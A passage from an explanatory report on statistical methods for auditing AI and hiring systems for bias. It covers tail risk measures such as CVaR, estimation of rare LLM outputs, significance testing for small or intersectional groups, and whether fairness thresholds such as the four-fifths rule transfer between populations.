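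An auditor should not assume that context will matter, either. Gaebler and colleagues found the same pattern of small gaps in every variation of their hiring test, including four rewordings of the prompt. Their test used complete job applications in a realistic task, whereas most of the evidence for instability comes from short benchmark questions or requests for invented text. Vladimirova and colleagues say a disclosure standard would be less urgent if large studies showed that conclusions were stable across prompts, settings and scoring methods.

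Phrasing needs separate treatment from other kinds of context, because members of different groups may word the same request differently. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) measured how far a model's answers diverged when it received the same questions in the styles of different groups. On a scale where zero means no difference, most divergences between groups were from 0.14 to 0.22, and the largest was 0.28. Rewriting the prompts in a neutral style and taking the majority answer from several runs reduced the largest to 0.22. A paired test that changes only the name would miss this effect because it holds the style constant. To find it, an auditor has to collect requests written by members of each group.

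## Measuring rare and extreme results

The tail of a distribution is its extreme end. An audit can involve tails made up of people, such as the top 1 percent of applicants by score, and tails made up of outputs, such as the one chatbot reply in two thousand that insults a customer's religion. An auditor can study extreme scores in any log that is long enough, but a rare output may never appear in an ordinary test.

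### A small gap at an extreme cut-off

Suppose two groups' scores follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread, but group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. A cut-off that admits half of group A admits 42 percent of group B, an impact ratio of 0.84. A cut-off that admits 1 percent of group A admits 0.58 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.58. The ratio drops even though the scores are the same, because a normal curve falls more steeply, relative to its height, further from the centre. The same shift therefore removes a larger share of group B's successful applicants when the cut-off is high.

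A difference in spread has a similar effect, even if the averages are equal. For a cut-off t,

selection rate = P(Z > (t − group's average) ÷ group's standard deviation),

where Z follows a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives group B's impact ratio in each case.

| Share of group A admitted | B's average is 0.2 lower | Same average, but B's spread is 0.9 and A's is 1 |
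|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) applies this formula to two equally good groups when the assessments of one contain more random error. The error widens that group's spread, so it gets more than its share of places whenever the employer takes fewer than half of the candidates. The opposite can happen if a system pulls uncertain scores towards the average. The group with the most uncertain scores then has the narrowest spread and the fewest people at the top.

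Distances that average over all cut-offs barely reflect these gaps, so the auditor has to measure them directly among the highest scores, which few people have. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap of 0.2 gives a z-score of 3.6 at the cut-off that admits half of group A. At the 1 percent cut-off, about ten people from group A and six from group B pass, and the z-score is only 1.1. The auditor would need about eleven times as many applicants to be as sure there as at the first cut-off. Fitting a curve to the middle of the scores and extending it upwards can't replace direct measurement, because real scores often depart from a normal curve at the extremes.

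In systems that search for suspects, being selected is the harm. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people. A system checks 100 facts about each person and flags anyone with at least three suspicious matches. Each fact matches by chance 0.5 percent of the time in the lightly watched neighbourhood and 2 percent of the time in the heavily watched one.

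| Matches required | Wrongly flagged, lightly watched | Wrongly flagged, heavily watched | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,440 | 32,330 | 22 |
| 5 | 17 | 5,270 | 306 |

A fourfold difference in exposure becomes a 22-fold difference in false alarms, and a stricter rule increases that ratio. Pollanen concludes that adjusting the threshold cannot remove the disparity and that only equal surveillance would. This conclusion follows from the model, which treats matches as independent and applies one threshold to everybody. But the stricter rule spares about 27,000 people in the heavily watched neighbourhood a false alarm, so choosing the rule with the lower ratio would leave them worse off. At extreme cut-offs, an auditor should report the number of people affected as well as the ratio.

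### The average of the worst outputs

To study rare outputs, an auditor needs a score for severity, say from 0 (harmless) to 1. Suppose the auditor collects 100 replies to each of two groups of users. All the replies to group A score 0.10. Of the replies to group B, 95 score 0.06 and five score 0.86, so both groups average 0.10.

Two measures from finance describe the tail. The quantile at level β, also called the value at risk, is the lowest score that at least a share β of outputs do not exceed. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst 1 − β of outputs:

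CVaR = 1 / (1 − β) × ∫ q(p) dp, for p from β to 1,

where q(p) is the quantile at level p.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all outputs | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 95 percent quantile | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Average of the worst 10 percent | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Average of the worst 5 percent | 0.10 | 0.86 |

Group B looks better off by the quantile, because exactly 95 percent of its replies score 0.06 and the quantile doesn't reflect the scores of the other 5 percent. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, prefer CVaR for this reason. But CVaR depends on the share of replies the auditor counts as the tail, as the last two rows show, so the auditor should fix that share before seeing any results.

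The difference between the two groups' CVaRs is a fairness measure, and here it is 0.76. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) describes this kind of comparison for risk measures in general.

"CVaR fairness" can also refer to a tail of groups instead of outputs, as in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023). With 50 equally weighted groups, an auditor might average the five largest gaps. If the tail is a single group, the measure is the largest gap. The measure is useful when there are many small groups, but it would miss the problem in the example above because it uses only each group's average.

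### Finding no bad outputs

If severe outputs occur at a rate p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

An auditor who finds no severe outputs in 3,000 trials can rule out only rates above about 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a system that handles a million requests would produce 1,000 severe outputs. To rule out rates above one in a million, the auditor would need 3 million trials with no severe outputs.

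Comparing groups is harder still. If the rates were 0.1 percent for one group and 0.2 percent for the other, 3,000 outputs per group would contain about three cases for the first and six for the second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and come from real use. Running 30 prompts 100 times each gives 3,000 trials but little evidence about how the system would respond to other prompts.

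### Estimating rates that are too low to count

Two 2026 papers estimate the rates of rare outputs with far fewer trials. Both measured harmful or excessive outputs in general, not bias between groups, but a bias auditor would face the same statistical problem.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept each request fixed and estimated how often a model's random choice of words leads to a harmful reply. They began by sending 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They compared a single reply, built from the most likely word at each step, with 10,000 random replies.

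| Model | Requests with a harmful reply: one try | Within 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Generating 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so they turned to importance sampling, an established method for rare events. The auditor samples from an altered version of the model that produces harmful replies more often, then corrects for the alteration:

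estimated rate = (1 / k) × sum over harmful replies of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model),

where k is the number of replies. Suppose 200 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and the altered model was 2,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them. The estimate is 200 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, or 0.0002. An auditor who took 500 replies from the original model would most likely have seen no harmful ones.

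Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to produce estimates that generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method requires the model's weights, because the auditor has to alter the model and calculate probabilities under both versions. The estimate can be far too low if the altered model seldom produces the kinds of harm that the original produces.

They also reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated rate of harmful replies was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect, but could hardly explain so large a change. The rate of rare outputs therefore also varies between contexts, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate in deployment.

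Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, varied the prompt instead. Their method needs only prompts and replies, so it also works on commercial models. It reaches a rare event in stages:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a fixed distribution and score the severity of each reply.
2. Keep the 10 percent of prompts with the most severe replies. Generate 900 more by making small random changes to those, rejecting any change that brings the severity below that level.
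3. Repeat until at least 10 percent of the replies reach the target severity.
4. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first three stages each had a rate of 10 percent and the last had a rate of 33.5 percent, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries, and direct sampling with that many would have produced only about one case. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3 percent, from 1,900 queries.

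The "severe" behaviour was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The team also measured extreme repetition on ten open models. Their prompts were strings of tokens chosen using random numbers, not requests from users. Changing the model that defined those prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say the figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method agreed with direct sampling in all four configurations where they compared the two, but they have not validated it for much rarer events.

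An auditor could try to adapt staged sampling to measure bias by scoring the difference between replies to a matched pair of prompts. The score would need many levels, because a yes-or-no score provides no intermediate stages. The prompts would also have to resemble real requests.

### Tail measures applied to bias

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) applied CVaR to bias. They gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three language-model judges scored the replies for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. Two of the judges were also among the models tested. The table shows the bias scores of four models.

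| Model | Average bias | Average of the worst 5 percent | Share of all bias from the worst 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.021 | 0.389 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.100 | 0.737 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.126 | 0.752 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.315 | 0.888 | 14% |

The last column, derived from the other two, shows what the tail measure adds. Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured bias came from about 45 prompts, few enough for its developer to examine one by one. Llama's bias was spread across the whole prompt set, so fixing its worst 45 replies would have reduced it only slightly.

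CVaR added almost nothing to the ranking of the models. On bias, the rankings by average and by CVaR differ only in the order of three neighbouring pairs. In the overall risk figures published by Abhishek and colleagues, every pair of models with a twofold difference in the tail also differs by a factor of at least 2.8 on average. These figures do not support their claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail.

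They also did not compare groups. Their scores measure how biased a reply is, so a model that is equally offensive about everyone could still score badly. The prompt set is too small for a comparison of the worst 5 percent of replies, which would cover about three of the 61 prompts mainly about disability and one or two of the 31 about sexual orientation.

Other studies compare groups but measure frequency instead of severity. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), replayed real requests to ChatGPT under different names and used a language model to judge whether each pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype. For gender, the rate was below 0.1 percent across a random sample of English prompts. When users asked for a story, the rate was above 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, but the other models stayed below 1 percent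 on every task. These rates are net of replies that reversed the stereotype. Subtracting those replies removes random variation, but it can also cancel real harms in opposite directions.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares how often models comply with harmful requests about different groups, and finds that many protect prominent racial and religious groups better than disabled people. An overall rate of harmful replies would hide this difference. The method in *Lumos* (2025) could give such comparisons a statistical guarantee, called a certificate. It adds the same random opening to prompts that differ only in a trait such as race or gender, has a judge decide whether the replies differ in meaning, and bases the certificate on those verdicts.

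*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models justify decisions about people from different groups. On all eight of its measures, including length and reading difficulty, the mean difference between groups was well above the median, so a few pairs of explanations differed far more than the rest. Some of those extremes may be ordinary variation between any two answers. Comparing pairs of explanations from a single group would show how large that variation is.

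### Keeping the tail below a limit

Chen and colleagues offer a way to limit the tail without retraining the model. It is a form of conformal risk control, a family of methods that use a rated sample to set a threshold with a stated level of confidence:

1. Collect prompts typical of real use and generate several replies to each. People rate how harmful the replies are, and software also scores them.
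2. For each possible cut-off on the software's score, find the worst human rating among the replies to each prompt that fall below it.
3. Calculate the CVaR of those ratings across prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cut-off at which the result is within the limit, provided that every lower cut-off also passes.
5. In use, generate replies until one scores below the cut-off.

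With a large enough sample, the tail stays within the limit at the chosen confidence level, even if the software scores harm inaccurately. Inaccurate scores only make the system discard more replies. The guarantee no longer holds if users start sending different kinds of prompts. The test used an old model, Llama 2 7B, and a toxicity classifier in place of human raters.

A limit on the overall tail does not protect every group. If group B in the earlier example makes up 10 percent of users, its severe replies are 0.5 percent of the total. The worst 5 percent of all replies then average 0.18, although the figure for group B alone is 0.86. A company that limits the overall figure to 0.2 would pass. To protect group B, it would need a separate limit for each group, just as *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) bounded CVaR separately for families in two financial situations.

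### Small samples and unreliable judges

CVaR is unstable because it uses only a small part of the data. Suppose group B's true rate of severe replies is 5 percent, as in the example, and an auditor collects 100 replies. About 12 percent of such samples would contain two or fewer severe replies, and the worst 5 percent of replies in those samples would average 0.38 or less instead of 0.86. With 1,000 replies, that average would fall below 0.6 less than 1 percent of the time. Auditors should therefore state how many outputs the tail contains.

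A judge's errors are a bigger problem for rare events than for common ones. Suppose one output in 1,000 is severely biased, and a judge catches every biased one but also flags 0.5 percent of harmless outputs. Five out of six flagged outputs will be false alarms. If the judge makes more false alarms on text about one group, the auditor will find a gap between groups that does not exist.

Repeated sampling gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, on average, has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless replies. Some of the increase that Angell and colleagues found after 10,000 tries could therefore be judging errors, and they acknowledge that such judges are fallible. The judge in the OpenAI study closely matched human ratings on gender but was less reliable on race.

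People can usually check the flagged outputs by hand because there are so few of them. They should also read a sample of the unflagged ones, since a judge may miss whole types of bias.

Audits need to count refusals separately. Chen and colleagues give a refusal a harm score of zero, and Vladimirova and colleagues note that many audits discard refusals. Either way, a chatbot that refused more of group B's requests could appear safer for group B.

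### Worst cases and ordinary use

A tail measure can also make rare harm look typical, especially if the auditor chose prompts that provoke it. *BEATS* (Abhishek, Erickson and Bandopadhyay, 2025) found some form of bias in 37.65 percent of replies to the 901 questions later used for SHARP. OpenAI measured a rate of harmful gender stereotypes below 0.1 percent on ordinary ChatGPT requests. The studies defined bias differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of the difference probably comes from the prompts.

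*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) warns that searching for the worst possible output can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice, and can also miss behaviour that does occur. It instead measures risk on a sample of prompts and uses the most extreme results to forecast the risk at a larger scale. This works only if the sample resembles future use.

The weight a worst case deserves depends on who can trigger it. If only a contrived prompt produces an insult, few customers will see it. But if the public can write to the system, someone who wants it to abuse a particular group will search for that prompt, so its rarity in ordinary use offers little protection.

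## Telling a real difference from noise, and setting a limit

The methods in the previous sections divide an audit's data into smaller groups, so each comparison has fewer cases. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 job applications. Comparing men with women takes one test, with about 5,000 people in each group. Dividing the same applications among 25 jobs and eight combinations of race and gender leaves an average of 50 people in each group. Comparing seven of the combinations with the eighth, for every job and at four cut-offs, takes 700 tests. Even if the system treats everyone alike, about 35 of those tests will be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

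### How large a group must be

A confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose a system selects 100 of 200 people from group A and 80 of 200 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.80. The usual 95 percent interval is

ratio × exp(±1.96 × √[(1 − s₁)/(n₁s₁) + (1 − s₂)/(n₂s₂)]),

where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes. Here it runs from 0.64 to just under 1. The auditor can barely rule out equal selection rates, and cannot tell whether the true ratio passes the four-fifths rule. Intervals like this suit a few comparisons that the auditor chose in advance.

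The number of people needed in each group to detect a gap is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. With true selection rates of 50 and 40 percent, n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people in each group. Detecting the same ratio between selection rates takes far more people when both rates are lower.

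| Higher selection rate | Lower selection rate | Impact ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 0.8 | 120 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 385 |
| 20% | 16% | 0.8 | 1,440 |
| 10% | 8% | 0.8 | 3,210 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.8 | 35,000 |

At a 50 percent selection rate, about 190 people in the disadvantaged group are enough if the other group is very large. An auditor who makes 20 comparisons and divides the 5 percent significance level among them needs about 730 in each group.

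These figures are for showing that a ratio is below 1. Showing that a system passes the four-fifths rule requires an interval entirely above 0.8. If the true ratio is 1, that takes about 315 people in each group at a 50 percent selection rate. If the true ratio is 0.9, it takes about 1,260.

### Shuffling the labels

Many distribution measures have no simple formula for their uncertainty. They also rarely equal zero in a finite sample, even when a system is fair. If scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups will average about 0.09 with 25 people in each group and about 0.009 with 2,500.

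A permutation test shows what chance alone would produce:

1. Calculate the measure for the real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random among the same people and calculate it again.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Divide the number of shuffled results at least as large as the real one by the number of shuffles, after adding 1 to both. This is the p-value.

The shuffling has to follow the design of the audit. If the data cover several jobs, the auditor shuffles labels within each job. In a paired test, the auditor swaps the two labels within each pair. The method fails with very small groups. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a two-sided test cannot produce a p-value below 0.10.

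Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, object that permutation tests assume identical distributions in all groups. This assumption can mislead an auditor who is comparing averages, though it is fine for testing whether the distributions differ at all. Suppose a group of 20 has scores twice as spread out as those in a group of 200, and both have the same true average. A permutation test of the averages would give a false positive about 25 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

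### Correcting for many comparisons

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor flags. The auditor ranks the p-values from m tests from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k/m × 0.05. The auditor then finds the largest k at which the p-value is within its limit, and flags that result and every result ranked before it. In this invented example with ten jobs, the other four p-values are all above 0.08.

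| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.030 | No |

The second job misses its limit, but the procedure flags it because the third and fourth jobs meet theirs. Without correction, the auditor would have flagged six jobs. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which uses 0.05/10 for every test, would have flagged only one.

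Benjamini–Hochberg suits screening whose results someone will investigate further, such as the pymetrics study, which used a correction of this type. Bonferroni is better when even one wrong accusation would do serious harm. Tang, Xie and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg works with their test when the groups do not overlap. Intersectional audits often break that condition, for example by counting Black women both as a separate group and among all women.

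Neither correction improves the estimate of any gap, and the largest gaps in small units are usually exaggerated by chance. Partial pooling addresses this by moving each unit's estimate towards the average:

estimate = w × gap in this unit + (1 − w) × average gap,

w = τ² / (τ² + e²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between units and e is the standard error of this unit's gap. Suppose the average gap is 5 points, τ is 5 points, and two jobs each have a measured gap of 30 points. A job with about 22 people in each group has a standard error of 15 points, so w is 0.1 and the estimate falls to 7.5 points. A job with about 560 people in each group has a standard error of 3 points, and its estimate is 23.

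This suits an audit of many similar units, such as the branches of one retailer. It is risky when one small unit may really be different, because a single discriminatory branch would look much like the rest. An auditor should therefore publish the unadjusted gap too.

### Certifying a system and flagging groups

Tang, Xie and colleagues propose a test that requires no shuffling and no assumption about the shape of the scores. It uses empirical likelihood, a method from the 1980s that measures how far the data would have to be distorted to make a disparity disappear. Suppose a system selects 8 of 10 people in a group, and the target is 50 percent:

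1. Give each person an equal weight of 0.1, so that the weighted selection rate is 80 percent.
2. Find the weights closest to equal that bring the rate to 50 percent. Each selected person gets 0.0625 and each rejected person gets 0.25.
3. Calculate

   −2 × sum of log(n × weight) = −2 × (8 log 0.625 + 2 log 2.5) = 3.85.

4. Compare the result with 3.84, the 5 percent limit for one group. A larger value counts as a significant disparity.

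The limit in step 4 is reliable only in large samples. In a group of 10, this result should not count as significant, though it passes the test, because a result at least this uneven would occur 11 percent of the time if the true rate were 50 percent. For yes-or-no decisions, the calculation is the same as a standard likelihood-ratio test, so the method is mainly useful for skewed data such as prediction errors or severity scores.

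The method flags groups by testing whether each group's disparity exceeds a chosen tolerance, then applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It also certifies systems by testing all groups together and issuing a "certificate of fairness" if it finds no significant disparity.

That certificate is misleading because a small sample makes it easy to obtain. With 50 people in each of two groups, an ordinary test would miss a true impact ratio of 0.8 (at a 50 percent selection rate) more than 80 percent of the time. A safer rule would certify a system only if the whole confidence interval is within the tolerance, which takes the larger samples calculated above.

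The researchers compared their empirical likelihood intervals with those from one bootstrap method, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 cases, their 95 percent intervals contained the true value 93.7 to 95.5 percent of the time, compared with 89.4 to 93.3 percent for the bootstrap. A simplified version of their method was over a thousand times faster than the bootstrap in the largest timed simulation, but it was less accurate when there were many groups and fewer cases. The smallest groups in the accuracy tests had about 200 members, so the results provide little evidence about rare combinations of traits.

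They also applied the method to COMPAS. Among defendants with a score of 5 or more, Black defendants reoffended more often than White defendants, with a 95 percent interval of 1.8 to 5.8 points for the difference. This interval is probably too narrow, because its width matches the uncertainty in the Black rate alone, as if the White rate were known exactly. ProPublica's figures imply that only about 850 White defendants scored 5 or more. Including the uncertainty in the White rate widens the interval to roughly 0 to 7.7 points, so the difference is at the edge of what chance could explain.

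This figure measures how often COMPAS was right when it flagged Black defendants. The paper's abstract calls the result a higher "positive prediction rate", which would instead mean that COMPAS flagged Black defendants more often.

### Very small groups

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, change the method according to the amount of data. They count the selected and rejected people inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use an ordinary confidence interval. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation:

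1. Add one imaginary person to each of the four counts.
2. Draw many sets of selection rates that are plausible given those counts.
3. Calculate the gap between the group and everyone else in each set.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the gaps, and flag the group if zero is outside it.

The table shows the gap for four groups in Adult, the census dataset, where the favourable decision is a prediction of high income. Intervals are in percentage points.

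| Group | People | Ordinary interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, "Other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The ordinary method gives a margin of error of about a point for the first gap, even though one group has only two people. This happens because the formula assigns no uncertainty to a group's rate when every member gets the same decision. The bootstrap gives the same false precision, since resampling two identical results always produces the same rate.

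The imaginary people affect the results for such small groups. When Ferrara and colleagues replaced them with information from the model's training data, one version of the first interval narrowed to between −23.6 and 3.7 points. For the group of 1,522, the choice made almost no difference.

Whether an audit can detect a disadvantage depends on the size of the group and the system's overall rejection rate. If a system rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least 9 members of a ten-person group before the gap is significant. If it rejects 90 percent of all applicants, the gap for a group with fewer than 35 members can never be significant, even if the system rejects every one of them. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this range of sizes a "no-power zone". An auditor cannot report a group in this range as fairly treated, because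 the test could not have detected a disadvantage.

Ferrara and colleagues want to replace fixed thresholds with significance tests, but in large groups these flag very small gaps. With 100,000 people in each group and selection rates near 50 percent, a gap of 0.44 points is significant, although the impact ratio is 0.99. In arguing against thresholds, they also describe the four-fifths rule as a difference of 0.2, when it is a ratio of 0.8. Selection rates of 10 and 5 percent differ by 0.05, but their impact ratio is 0.5. The proposed procedure tests each group separately, so an auditor with many groups still needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

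### Measures that change from sample to sample

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, tested how much standard fairness measures vary from sample to sample. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 cases from each of eight datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and health insurance. In one experiment they trained a new model on each sample, and in the other they kept one model and changed only the cases used to measure it. The measures varied widely in both, especially on a dataset of home-equity credit applications.

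Only the second experiment resembles an audit of a finished system, and sampling error explains much of what it found. With 500 people in each group and selection rates near 50 percent, chance alone moves the measured gap by up to 6 percentage points either way in 95 percent of samples. If one group makes up a tenth of the sample, the range is about 10 points either way. Equal-opportunity gaps vary more because their calculation includes only people whose true outcome was good.

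Ehyaei and colleagues propose reporting a worst case instead of the measured gap. Their method imagines small changes in people's features, with a limit on the size of the changes, and finds the ones that would make the gap largest. In its simplest form,

worst-case gap = measured gap + share of the favoured group just below the boundary + share of the other group just above it.

Suppose the selection rates are 50 and 45 percent, 4 percent of the favoured group narrowly miss selection, and 3 percent of the other group are narrowly selected. The measured gap is 5 points, but the worst-case gap is 12, because small changes could raise the first rate to 54 percent and lower the second to 42. The general version limits the average change, measured by a Wasserstein distance, so it allows larger changes for a few people.

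The researchers proved that, in a large enough sample, the worst-case gap is very likely to be at least as large as the true one. This usually held when they trained 10,000 models on samples of the home-equity data. But an auditor needs detailed access to the model to calculate how far each person is from the boundary, and must also decide how large a change to allow, for which there is no natural value in the theory. The method keeps each person's group and true outcome fixed, so it does not cover a population in which more people default or the groups make up different shares.

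*Beyond Static Bias* examined CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays on which research teams compete to detect diseases. Bias in the dataset was small and hardly varied across the five most common conditions, but the leading models' fairness gaps fluctuated unpredictably. Checking that a dataset is balanced is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model. Some of the fluctuation may be noise, because error rates for each disease are estimated from the limited number of patients who have it. An auditor should subtract that noise, as in the earlier calculation for contexts, before calling a model unstable.

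The set of people an audit treats as similar can also be unstable. Some audits, including one in the AI Fairness 360 toolkit, compare each person's result with those of their nearest neighbours in the data. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, shows that small errors in the data can change who those neighbours are, and so change the audit's result even when every prediction stays the same. The neighbours are certain to stay the same only if the nearest person outside the group is further away than the furthest neighbour by more than four times the largest error.

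### Can a threshold move between populations?

Once an auditor knows how uncertain a measure is, someone still has to decide which values are acceptable. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* against using the same threshold everywhere when decisions involve people in different places, as in credit or policing.

Their measure compares pairs of people with similar merit. A pair counts against the system if only one person gets a bad outcome and that person lives in the area with more members of the protected group. Pairs count for more when their areas differ more.

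Even a fair system scores above zero on this measure. If two similar people each have an independent 50 percent chance of rejection, there is a 25 percent chance that only the one from the area with more minority residents is rejected. If each has a 10 percent chance, the figure is 9 percent. A fair system's score therefore depends on how many people it rejects and on who lives where.

Jafta and colleagues estimate what a fair system would score in the population under audit:

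1. Before anyone looks at the outcomes, the regulator decides which qualifications count as merit and how much geographical variation is legitimate. Local labour markets, for example, might explain some differences between areas.
2. The auditor fits a model that predicts outcomes from merit and a smooth map of the city, leaving out race and the racial make-up of areas.
3. The auditor uses the model's probabilities to generate 499 sets of random outcomes for the same people.
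4. The auditor calculates the disparity in each set. These values form the reference distribution.
5. If the real disparity is larger than about 95 percent of them, the auditor flags the system.

The researchers tested this on simulated cities with 800 residents, where they knew which systems were fair. They first set a threshold using fair cities without geographical clustering. When they applied it to fair cities with harmless clustering, it wrongly flagged 9.2 percent of them, or 21.0 percent when the auditor had perfect information about merit and neighbourhoods. Using a reference distribution for each city reduced these figures to 3.4 and 6.2 percent, but it also reduced the share of unfair cities detected in the realistic audit from 27.4 to 22.4 percent.

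Two of the simulated cities, which the researchers chose to illustrate the problem, got the wrong verdict from the borrowed threshold:

| | City A, fair | City B, unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Measured disparity | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441, flagged | 0.0441, not flagged |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508, not flagged | 0.0396, flagged |

The false-alarm rate of a borrowed threshold fell from 25.0 percent in cities of 400 people to 17.8 percent in cities of 1,600, although such a threshold is described in the abstract as becoming "relatively worse" in larger samples. The share of the variation that came from differences between cities did grow, and a larger sample of one city cannot remove that variation.

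The verdict also depends on how much geographical variation the regulator accepts as legitimate. The protocol controls this with a grid of points laid over the map, where a finer grid allows more local variation. These results are for auditors with perfect information about merit and neighbourhoods:

| Variation allowed in the reference | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged |
|---|---|---|
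| None | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| 2 × 2 grid | 10.4% | 55.0% |
| 3 × 3 grid | 4.4% | 46.6% |
| 4 × 4 grid | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.6% | 11.0% |

A coarse grid makes harmless clustering look like discrimination, and a fine grid makes real discrimination look harmless. The data cannot determine which grid is right, because harmless clustering and discrimination can produce the same map. A company that could choose the grid after seeing the results could often clear itself, so the protocol fixes the grid in advance. Even with the grid fixed, the realistic audit missed almost four in five unfair cities, so a system that passes may still be unfair.

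### The case for a fixed rule

The four-fifths rule avoids this argument about references. An employer can calculate an impact ratio before buying a tool and know which results will attract attention. A regulator can compare results across employers and years without building a statistical model for each. Companies can still look for a favourable unit of analysis, but they cannot redefine what a fair system would have scored.

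The simulated cities are also weak evidence against 0.8, because the impact ratio has a more stable baseline. If two groups have the same true selection rate, the true ratio is 1 in every population. Chance still affects the measured ratio, particularly because the rule compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. If a system selects 50 percent of every group in the long run, an audit of four groups of 100 people each will find a ratio below 0.8 for at least one group about 40 percent of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, this almost never happens.

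An auditor can therefore keep 0.8 as the limit on the size of a gap and use a reference distribution to check whether chance could have produced the gap. The Uniform Guidelines already allow for something similar, since they call for caution when a low ratio is based on small numbers. The 0.8 limit is a policy choice about how large a gap to tolerate, and it can't be derived from a reference distribution.

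Distances between score distributions have no established limit, and a fixed one would be hard to justify. For example, a maximum Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.05 would fail most fair systems tested on 25 people per group, if scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The auditor instead needs a reference distribution of distances for each audit, and the simplest way to build one is to shuffle the group labels within each job. This assumes the groups are equally qualified for each job. If they are not, the reference must account for qualifications, and someone must decide which qualifications are legitimate.

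## Reporting the results and acting on them

An audit that follows the previous sections can produce dozens of figures. New York City specifies which ones an employer must publish, while US federal law and the EU's AI Act leave most of that choice to whoever runs the audit or brings the case.

### New York City's Local Law 144

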